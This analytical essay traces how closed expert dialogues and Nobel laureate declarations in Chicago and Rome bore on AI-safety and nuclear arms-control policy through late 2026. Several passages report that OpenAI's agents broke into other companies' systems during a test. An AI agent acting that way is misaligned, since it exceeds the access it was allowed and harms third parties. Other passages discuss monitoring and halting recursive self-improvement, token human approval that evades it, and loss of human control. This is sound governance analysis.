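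The clearest overlap with later practice is at the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to host the Shanghai dialogue. Some of its researchers signed the statement. In the same week, the laboratory published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines and early warnings for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that researchers then tested 18 large models for signs of crossing these thresholds. Concordia is an interested source, because it co-wrote the framework and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

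The dialogues are one of several plausible influences on the framework, but the similarity does not prove that they produced it. American companies had already published policies with comparable thresholds, which the laboratory could have copied. Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a study of China's AI safety association, concluded more cautiously that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems and take different forms in each.

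Hinton also had unusual personal access to senior officials. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, he met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summaries mention AI safety only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether he raised any of the dialogue's proposals.

A year later, President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of this AI-specific risk, but warns that he may not have meant the same thing as Western researchers. Chinese officials also use "human control" to mean preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI, as well as preventing a model from resisting its developers. Scientists from both countries could therefore sign the same statement about control but disagree about what would violate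 it.

### US–China talks and the 2024 leaders' statement

Earlier private talks focused on military AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, first led the American side. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how people should supervise those weapons. They later published a joint glossary, which was modest but useful if the two sides were using the same words differently. AI companies also met Chinese experts behind closed doors in the months before the Beijing dialogue.

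The American half of the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear use can be explained without these talks. The United States had already made a broader promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva that month to discuss AI. The case for crediting the talks is that they had dealt with human control of military AI for years and included a former Chinese diplomat with good connections.

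The talks may have mattered more on the Chinese side, by making a request from Washington seem less suspect. No published document shows a Chinese participant taking the proposal to the leadership or an official citing the dialogue. The evidence is weaker than for Pugwash's 1962 black box proposal, which was specific and had a dated text. In 2024 the leaders agreed on a general principle that was already in circulation, so historians can learn very little about its origin from the wording.

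### From self-improvement to the Rome clauses

The participants in Rome said in the declaration published by the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor such systems and halt them if necessary. No published draft shows who proposed the clause, but the idea goes back at least to the Asilomar principles.

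Monitoring might fail if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation does enough of the research to halve the time needed for the next. The generations then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months, and so on. If outside evaluators need three months to test each one, they keep up for 21 months and then fall behind. The times add up to 12/(1 − 0.5) = 24 months, so in theory all later generations would arrive within the three months after that.

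Real progress would hit limits, because even a clever researcher has to wait for chips, electricity and experiments. The result also depends heavily on the rate at which each generation shortens the time. If each shortened it by only a tenth, the same evaluators could keep up for more than seven years. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic. Researchers who expect a slow rate reasonably see less need for a special rule, while those who fear a fast one want the rule early, since a government could hardly write it in three months.

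The Rome clause is weaker than the first Beijing red line. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to be able to improve itself without human approval and assistance, while the Rome participants would allow full automation if somebody could watch and stop it. A company could also get around the Rome clause by having one employee approve each step and saying that the process was not fully automated. That employee might have no more real control than an officer who only confirms a computer's warning.

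Still, the clause places a duty on governments as well as companies. The ability to stop an AI system also has some support in Beijing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of superhuman AI, collects Chinese statements on the subject in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One includes the hope that humanity will be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

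The Rome participants also called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown" through shared mechanisms such as verification and evaluations. They asked these bodies to make a slowdown possible, but did not state a speed, a start date or a condition for resuming.

The argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone may lose. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented values for one company's outcome, where higher is better.

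| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better for the company whatever its rival does. But if both race, each gets one point instead of the three it would get if both slowed down. A promise to slow down does not help on its own, since each company gains by breaking it.

If verification exposes a cheat with probability q and the others impose a penalty F, secret racing is worth 4 − qF points on average, and it is no longer worthwhile when qF exceeds one. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed five points, which is more than the prize for racing alone, but with an 80 per cent chance it need only exceed 1.25 points.

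The example assumes that winning the race is worthwhile. A company convinced that racing would cause a disaster might slow down without a threat of punishment, if it believed its rivals saw the same danger. Evaluations could help by persuading everyone that the danger was real. People who think the risks are exaggerated disagree with the proposal most on this point, because they think a slowdown has definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits.

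### "Pacing the Frontier"

Twelve days after the Rome signing, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

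In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi counted 1,224 signatories the next day and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The total soon passed 1,300. No company is known to have endorsed the Rome declaration in this way.

The two requests are similar. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the employees' letter requests the ability to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The Rome participants likewise asked for mechanisms for a slowdown. But the employees limited their request to automated AI development and addressed only the American government, while the Rome text covers frontier AI generally. Clarke calls the employees' request vague, a criticism that applies equally to the Rome clause on a slowdown.

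The assembly may not have inspired the letter. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic were at Castel Gandolfo, so ideas could have passed in either direction. However, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in on 21 July, between the two events, which gave employees a more obvious reason to sign. The letter also involved several rival companies, so its organisers had probably been working on it for more than twelve days.

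The letter provides a kind of evidence that laureates cannot, because its signatories work on the systems in question and many would lose money or influence if development slowed. Their concern is therefore harder to dismiss as ignorance or envy. But their employers gave up little when they endorsed it, because the signatories asked a government to help build tools and did not require any company to stop development.

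In September, legislators behind three American state laws on frontier AI safety used a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) to call on all frontier laboratories to establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing "immediately". They wanted the laboratories to coordinate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. This at least addresses when a slowdown should end, although somebody would have to decide how to compare the two.

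### Public scientific assessment

Closed dialogues produce recommendations without showing readers much of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, the main result of Bletchley, mostly presents evidence rather than recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

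A reader who doubts a claim in such a report can check it against the references. The London signatories, by contrast, wrote only "we assess" before some of their most alarming judgements. They may have been right, but outsiders have to trust them. A report can also describe a disagreement at length, which is hard to do in a joint statement.

The UN General Assembly added a second assessment in August 2025 by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members, including Bengio, are to summarise evidence each year without prescribing policy. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that the panel aimed to deliver its first report before a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

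These assessments and the closed dialogues involve some of the same people. Bengio co-founded IDAIS and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the other three IDAIS founders have been among the report's senior advisers. This overlap makes efficient use of a few knowledgeable people, but it also means that agreement between the dialogues and the report is weaker confirmation than if different people had reached the same conclusions.

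Public consultation can reveal priorities that a small group misses. The organisers of the UN dialogue consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A meeting of safety researchers could easily assume that the rest of the world shares its priorities, then find that the governments whose support it needs want something else.

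The main weakness of public assessments is that they are slow. An annual report will be months out of date when a new model appears, whereas the London group drafted and signed its statement in three days. Assessments also leave ministers to work out what to do. Singapore has tried something in between. Participants in an expert exchange there in May 2026 contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It covers topics such as how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to build secure testing facilities. Rival states can support such research more easily than limits on AI, because they don't have to give anything up.

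### What does not transfer from arms control

The specialists whom Pugwash convened in Rome on 13 July thought that traditional arms control offered useful lessons for AI but no model to copy, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and private companies do much of the development. They therefore doubted that a single treaty or institution would be enough, and expected several layers of rules, including bans, political commitments, voluntary standards, export controls and industry codes.

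It is hard to say what to prohibit because the same AI model can be used for both attack and defense. A missile interceptor has one purpose, but a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker break in or help the owner repair the fault first. To deal with this, the London signatories wanted developers to give trusted defenders access to the most capable models before wider release. This works only while the developer controls the model, since nobody can recall a model whose weights (its internal parameters) are public.

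Because private companies own AI systems, an agreement to slow AI development would have to cover them. The governments that signed the 1972 missile defence treaty could order their own armed forces to comply, but a government that promised an AI slowdown would first need laws to restrict its companies and a way to monitor them. Companies might make their own agreement, but rivals that jointly restrict their products risk breaking competition law, which is one reason to involve governments.

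AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register training runs above a certain amount of computing power or capability. Suppose a treaty caps computing power at a fixed level, and each year better methods halve the amount needed for the same result. After three years, a developer who stays under the cap can build a system that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly or limit capability directly, which is harder to measure.

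Verification is the most difficult problem. Inspectors can count missiles, and seismometers can detect nuclear explosions. A large data centre is visible too, but an outsider cannot tell from its size or electricity use whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. A full inspection would expose trade secrets and perhaps model weights, which a spy could copy in hours. IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), suggested independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. It presented comprehensive verification as something for the future.

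Chinese specialists have discussed the same problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, Dong proposes that scientists from several countries work out how to check a system independently without exposing its weights. Dong concedes that politics would still play a part, because someone has to decide where to set the red lines and which data to use in the tests.

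This suggests that the 1958 Conference of Experts, where scientists worked out which nuclear tests monitors could detect, is a better model for AI than any declaration. A similar group for AI could identify the promises about training or testing that outsiders can already check. Governments might then agree on those first, even if that left out the most worrying activities, as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

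The Pugwash specialists thought governance should concentrate on how people weaponize and apply AI, and should not attempt to regulate all AI development. Three days later, however, participants in the Rome assembly called for limits on self-improvement and a possible slowdown of development itself. The Pugwash view is more practical, because a rule on nuclear command or military targeting affects fewer people and doesn't restrict useful research. But it assumes that the danger comes from use. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, so a rule that applied only after a model was deployed would have come too late.

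### Companies at the table

Critics of these dialogues worry that AI companies have too much influence over them. The Pugwash specialists shared this concern, and observed that the leading firms shape how others understand the threats and which kinds of restraint seem realistic. Companies can have this influence without lying. If their staff are the only people in a room who know how a model works, the others will find it hard to respond when the staff call a proposal impossible.

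Company staff have attended most of the IDAIS meetings. The Beijing signatories included the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. Their presence evidently did not keep out requests that would be expensive for their employers. In Beijing, the signatories asked developers to prove that their systems would not cross red lines and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories from companies did not commit their employers to any of these requests.

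The usual reply to the criticism is that the companies know more than anyone else. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* argues that they usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. Several had restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. But the article adds that the industry has often not limited its commercially valuable models. It proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny.

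The Pugwash specialists pointed out that companies often lack expertise in nuclear issues, while governments do not understand well enough how companies design and deploy their systems. This is a good reason to include company staff in the dialogues, but not to let them write the conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists industry and civil society groups among its reviewers, but independent experts kept control of the text. A closed dialogue could divide the work in the same way, and it would be more convincing if it published the companies' objections.

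### Official talks in September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms. At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November.

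The possible agenda is very similar to the London statement. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentions AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to people outside government. Five months earlier, the London signatories had asked the United States and China in particular to work together on the second issue.

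An even closer precedent is a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, which Concordia AI ran in Shanghai in July 2025 with Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders do not know whether anyone proposed an incident channel or passed the idea to an official. The organisers might deserve some credit for the agreement, but this is almost impossible to establish because of the secrecy that helped participants speak freely. Officials also had their own reasons to act after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and hotlines are a familiar tool between rival powers.

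The channel will need technical work that expert meetings can do well. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents require a call to the other side. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither government has much reason to discuss slowing down.

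## What became of the Chicago and Rome recommendations

By late November 2026, sixteen months after the Chicago declaration and four months after the one from Rome, governments had met few of the Chicago requests. Where they had moved toward what the participants wanted, they usually had reasons that predated the declaration.

### How to judge influence

A claim that a meeting was influential can be about output, uptake, outcome or attribution. Output is the text itself, with its signatures and press coverage. Uptake means that officials cite the text or use it in their work. Outcome means that a policy changes in the way the participants wanted. Attribution means showing that the policy would have changed less, or not at all, without the meeting.

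A match between a declaration and a later policy is at most evidence that a recommended step was taken, not that the declaration influenced the policy. The Chicago participants deliberately chose steps they thought attainable, which meant steps that some governments already favoured. Such a list will match some later policies even if no official reads it.

Political scientists try to establish what caused a decision by process tracing. They work out what should have happened before the decision if each explanation were true, then look for signs of it in memos, drafts, minutes and interviews. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished tests of an explanation by how much they can prove. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. For example, if a declaration is said to have caused a decision, it must have come first. A smoking gun, such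 as a memo in which an official recommends a policy and cites the declaration as the reason, is strong evidence if found, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly.

Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a ten per cent chance that a declaration helped bring about a policy. Each row starts from that ten per cent and revises it using Bayes' rule.

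| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the declaration mattered | Chance if it did not | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy matches the declaration | 100% | 60% | 16% |
| A memo cites the declaration as a reason | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| No such memo turns up | 80% | 99% | 8% |
| The decision came before the declaration | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Most government files from 2025 and 2026 are still closed, and there seems to be no published study that traces the Chicago declaration through speeches, parliamentary debates and United Nations papers. For most of the requests, it has therefore not been established whether the declaration had any influence.

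Specialists outside government took up the text. In the Institute of International Relations Prague's *Alarming and Stimulating Appeals by Nobel Prize Winners and Nuclear Experts* (2025), the researcher Miroslav Tůma summarised the requests for Czech readers. This interest came from the kind of reader who already follows such declarations.

### Nuclear testing

The Chicago participants wanted all states to recommit to the moratorium on nuclear explosions and to bring the test-ban treaty into force. No state is known to have carried out a full-scale test since North Korea did in 2017, but commitment to the moratorium has weakened. In October 2025, three and a half months after the assembly, President Trump said that the United States would resume testing. He wanted to be on equal terms with Russia and China, according to *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных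 испытаний*, an interview with Robert Floyd, the Chicago keynote speaker, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Both countries deny Trump's accusation that they test in secret. Floyd warned of a "domino effect" if any major power tested.

Russia has promised not to test nuclear weapons first, but this conditional promise falls short of what the participants asked for. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the international agencies in Vienna, urged nuclear-armed states to keep strictly to their testing moratoria but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing. If the United States tested, Russia would take "proportional" countermeasures.

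In September 2026, Daryl Kimball reported in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The absence of a US test so far shows little about the administration's intentions, because the US nuclear weapons agency has estimated that a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare and a fully instrumented one two to three years.

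The treaty itself is no closer to entering into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th state recently ratified it, but all 44 listed states must ratify it before it takes effect, and nine still have not. Kimball says progress with the nine has "ground to a halt".

There is also a dispute about what counts as a test. The treaty bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Distant sensors may miss a very small one, and on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. Kimball therefore supports a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, for the United States, Russia and China to bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. These experiments use nuclear material but should not start a chain reaction. The visits would address the current accusations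 more directly than more statements in favour of the moratorium.

### New START and its limits

The Chicago declaration's most specific request was for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START immediately and respect the treaty's central limits in the meantime. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped warheads and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so the numerical limits were the main part of the treaty that remained.

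On 22 September 2025, two months after the assembly, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer nearly matched the participants' earlier request, so it passes the hoop test. But Russia had already promised to respect the limits when it suspended the treaty in 2023. Putin was extending an existing policy, which also suited a country fighting an expensive war. Without a document from Moscow that mentions the assembly, the match is weak evidence that the assembly influenced the offer.

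Accounts of the American response differ. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Moscow says it never received one, but Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, reports that Putin made the offer again in connection with the November summit in Shenzhen and that Trump rejected it.

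Accounts conflict on whether talks on a successor have begun. In October 2026 Trump told an interviewer that he was negotiating reductions with Russia and China, according to Kommersant's *Трамп*, but he gave no details. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for negotiations to begin urgently, which suggests that they were not under way. After the summit, Portal Obronny reported that they had not started.

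### Talks with China

The participants asked China to begin "substantive and sustained discussions" on its growing arsenal. A few weeks later, in August 2025, China declined to join talks with the United States and Russia, saying their arsenals were far larger than its own.

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point statement, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. In the last point, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

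On paper, this is the closest any of the Chicago recommendations came to success. China had resisted such talks, and the participants had also asked all states for more dialogue on risk reduction. But the leaders set no date, and the text does not mention China's arsenal or numerical limits. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to a Reuters report published in The Korea Times as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball called the reaffirmation "positive" but wanted action on disarmament. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thought China had done well by not committing to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair.

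The statement shows no sign of the laureates' influence. The sentence about nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the five permanent members of the Security Council had repeated it in January 2022. Trump has wanted three-way nuclear talks since his first term. These facts explain the wording and the American interest without the Chicago recommendations. They do not explain why China agreed to a dialogue in 2026 after refusing talks in 2025, but the simplest explanation is that it was hosting the summit and gave up very little by agreeing.

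### Missile defence and space

The request that China, Russia and the United States forgo "massive investments" in missile defence came after the largest such investment had begun. Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025. In May he put the cost at $175 billion, and Congress approved about $25 billion in early July, days before the participants met. In November 2026, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, a paper from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's policy institute, still listed Golden Dome as an example of nuclear-armed states choosing deterrence over cooperation.

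The participants also wanted the three governments to acknowledge the "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms. Negotiators had put this idea into the preamble of New START in 2010, and Russia and China used it to criticise Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025. Use of the word in a future communiqué would therefore not show that the Chicago text had any influence.

The participants asked all nations to reaffirm and update the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The worry, Kanuparthi explains, is that a single nuclear detonation in space could disable thousands of satellites, including those that nuclear command depends on. In April 2024 Russia had already vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. States have never amended the treaty, and an update would now be harder to negotiate because the plans for Golden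 Dome include interceptors in orbit. These would carry no nuclear warheads, so the present treaty allows them. The United States could reaffirm the existing ban without changing its plans, but a new rule on space weapons might restrict Golden Dome.

### Crisis communications

*From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States and Russia still carry out many of the risk-reduction measures they agreed during the Cold War. Both have centres that exchange notifications around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to reassure Russia that the raised US alert was not directed at it. China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and almost none with the United States.

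The Chicago participants wanted more secure communication lines among all nuclear-armed states. The record since then is mixed. China voluntarily warned the United States before a long-range missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, as it had in 2024, but it has rejected calls for a new agreement to make such warnings routine. In Shenzhen, Xi called for open channels and mechanisms to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considers a three-way agreement on launch notifications one of the more feasible next steps, since Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States.

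### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

One recommendation was that every state publicly recommit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members review it about every five years. The 2026 Review Conference was the obvious occasion, but it was the third in a row to end without a consensus document.

Kimball said in his speech at Castel Gandolfo that the five nuclear-weapon states removed passages from the draft that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions on an "urgent" basis. The last version only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue" that could facilitate arms control discussions later. He said the American delegation pressed for attention to China's build-up and that it claimed to have proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and testing, an offer he found vague.

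A few governments can make a consensus conference fail even when the others readily recommit to the treaty in their own speeches, so the failure doesn't mean that states repudiated the treaty. But the governments that weakened the text were the ones the participants most needed to persuade.

### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The Chicago participants asked states to support a new UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. On 17 July 2025, one day after they signed, the Secretary-General announced its 21 members. The timing could give the false impression that the announcement was a response to their request.

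The General Assembly created the panel in December 2024, before the declaration was issued, so the declaration could not have led to its creation. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel. It is due to report in 2027 on how a nuclear war would affect the climate, agriculture, health and economies, from local to global scale. Outside support may still help the panel then, because governments that opposed its creation are likely to question its findings.

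### The record so far

The table gives the position in late November 2026 for each paragraph of requests addressed to states.

| Chicago request | Addressee | Position | Trace of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommit to the test moratorium, bring the test-ban treaty into force | All states | No known full-scale tests, but US and Russian statements are less firm, nine ratifications missing | Not established |
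| Successor to New START, limits kept meanwhile | Russia, United States | Treaty expired, no successor talks, US declined Putin's offer on limits | Not established |
| Talks on China's arsenal | China | General dialogue on risk promised, arsenal not mentioned | None in the Shenzhen text |
| Human control of nuclear use, more decision time, two-person rule | All nuclear-armed states | Promises of human control that began in 2022, the US president can still order a launch alone | Not established |
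| Forgo massive missile defence | China, Russia, United States | Golden Dome continues | Not established |
| Reaffirm and update the Outer Space Treaty | All nations | Not amended | Not established |
| More secure crisis lines and talks | All nuclear-armed states | Older US–Russian measures survive, three-way dialogue promised | None in the Shenzhen text |
| Recommit to the NPT | All states | Review Conference ended without consensus | Not established |
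| Support the UN panel | All states | Panel appointed, report due in 2027 | Ruled out as a cause, since the panel came first |

The fourteenth request was for scientists, civil society and communities of faith to put pressure on leaders. The Rome assembly is the best evidence that anyone acted on it. A cardinal who had been in Chicago presides over one of the institutions that helped organise the assembly, and several of the Chicago organisers took part. The Chicago declaration's influence on the Rome declaration is therefore clearer than its influence on any government.

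### After Rome

People close to the subject reacted quickly to the Rome declaration. Cardinal Reina endorsed it at the signing, and Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) reprints his words. His endorsement is not independent uptake, because he is a senior churchman and the text was signed at the end of a Vatican-hosted meeting. The European Leadership Network published a commentary within two weeks, and the magazine of Kimball's association ran a report in September. Any public signatures added through Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons* count as output rather than uptake.

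Governments came closest to addressing one of the declaration's main concerns in November. Eight days before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Russia was discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. The leaders' statement does not mention AI. If the report was right, the proposal either failed or was not ready. The three countries could take it up again in the dialogue they have promised, and drafts from those talks would be much more useful to a historian than the final wording.

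### The organisers' own measure

The Chicago organisers did not promise quick results. On the assembly's website, Kanuparthi describes the goal as a steady push in the right direction that would "keep the nuclear danger from getting worse". Daniel Holz has suggested that avoiding a return to nuclear testing would count as success.

Preventing nuclear tests is a sensible goal, since one test could well lead to several. But the absence of tests is a poor measure of the assembly's influence, because the United States had not tested for 33 years before the assembly met. Even if the chance of a major power testing had been as high as ten per cent a year, there would have been an 87 per cent chance of no test in the sixteen months after Chicago (0.9^(16/12)), with or without a declaration. Holz's measure would be more informative if a government had made firm plans to test and then dropped them,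 because historians could ask who had argued against them.

The period has gone badly by the broader standard of keeping the danger from getting worse. A treaty lapsed, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. The organisers could fairly answer that nobody knows how much worse things would otherwise have been. But no evidence could then show that the declaration had failed, so they would do better to name in advance the decisions they hope to affect.

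Clarke quotes Brian Schmidt making a more modest claim for Rome, that bringing the groups together "has clarified the risk". If nuclear specialists and AI researchers left with a better understanding of each other's work, it was useful to them whatever governments did. The organisers could have measured this by asking participants the same questions before and after the meeting.

Nikita Gryazin, who wrote the European Leadership Network commentary, calls the Rome text a useful starting point whose value depends on whether governments, international organisations and technology companies turn it into practical safeguards. That is true of almost any non-binding text, but he also says, more helpfully, which institutions should do the work. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT already meet regularly, and he wants them to agree on an agenda covering human control, communication about incidents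 and the treatment of AI-generated assessments. He suggests that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe could examine how its existing rules on announcing military exercises should apply to AI. An outsider could check in a year whether either group had put the subject on its agenda.

### Why some governments and analysts reject the requests

Requests sometimes go unmet because some governments and analysts know the arguments and think they are wrong, especially on missile defence.

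In 2023 a commission appointed by both parties in Congress to review American nuclear strategy recommended defences able to defeat "coercive" attacks by Russia or China. By this it meant a small strike, or the threat of one, intended to frighten the United States out of defending an ally. On this view, a defence that can stop only a few warheads strengthens deterrence, because the attacker would have to launch many and might decide that this is too dangerous. Kanuparthi's case for the assembly is essentially the one scientists made against missile defence in the 1960s.

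Supporters and opponents of missile defence disagree mainly about what drives America's rivals. China began its present expansion when the United States had only 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles. Supporters conclude that American restraint did not lead to Chinese restraint. Opponents answer that China was preparing for the defences it expected later. China publishes too little about its planning to settle this. Portal Obronny reports that China wants the United States to give up missile defence as a condition for arms control. This fits the opponents' view, but the demand could also be a convenient way to refuse arms control.

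The other main dispute is about talks that leave China out. The Chicago participants asked China to hold separate discussions while Russia and the United States negotiated a treaty. American officials object that a treaty with Russia alone would limit the forces the United States needs to deter both Russia and China, while leaving China free to build up its own. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February 2026 that the United States would push for talks among all three countries. Perry World House likewise doubts that the old kind of treaty can work with "three nuclear 'peers'", and expects more from agreements on AI in the nuclear field.

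China objects that a freeze would lock in its numerical disadvantage. Portal Obronny cites estimates of about 600 warheads for China, against stockpiles of 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia, so a freeze would fix the ratios at roughly one to six and one to seven. China also relies on secrecy to protect its smaller force, and the data exchanges that reassure Washington and Moscow would help an enemy target that force.

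Every state that joins makes an agreement harder, because two countries have one bilateral relationship to settle, three have three, and five have ten. Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account if its talks with the United States resume. Kimball fears that a five-sided negotiation would lead to inaction, and wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China immediately. His proposal is close to the Chicago position and is persuasive if the aim is to get some agreement soon, but it is less persuasive to an official who thinks a treaty with Russia would remove China's incentive to negotiate.

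Limits on launchers might be easier to accept than limits on warheads. According to Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist who attended the Chicago assembly and is cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, China is unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills all its silos. The United States, Russia and China could therefore all promise to observe that limit without China having to give anything up. Kimball proposes that all five NPT nuclear powers freeze their launchers at current numbers, which satellites could largely verify. But neither arrangement would stop the United States and Russia from adding warheads to their missiles, many of which can carry several.
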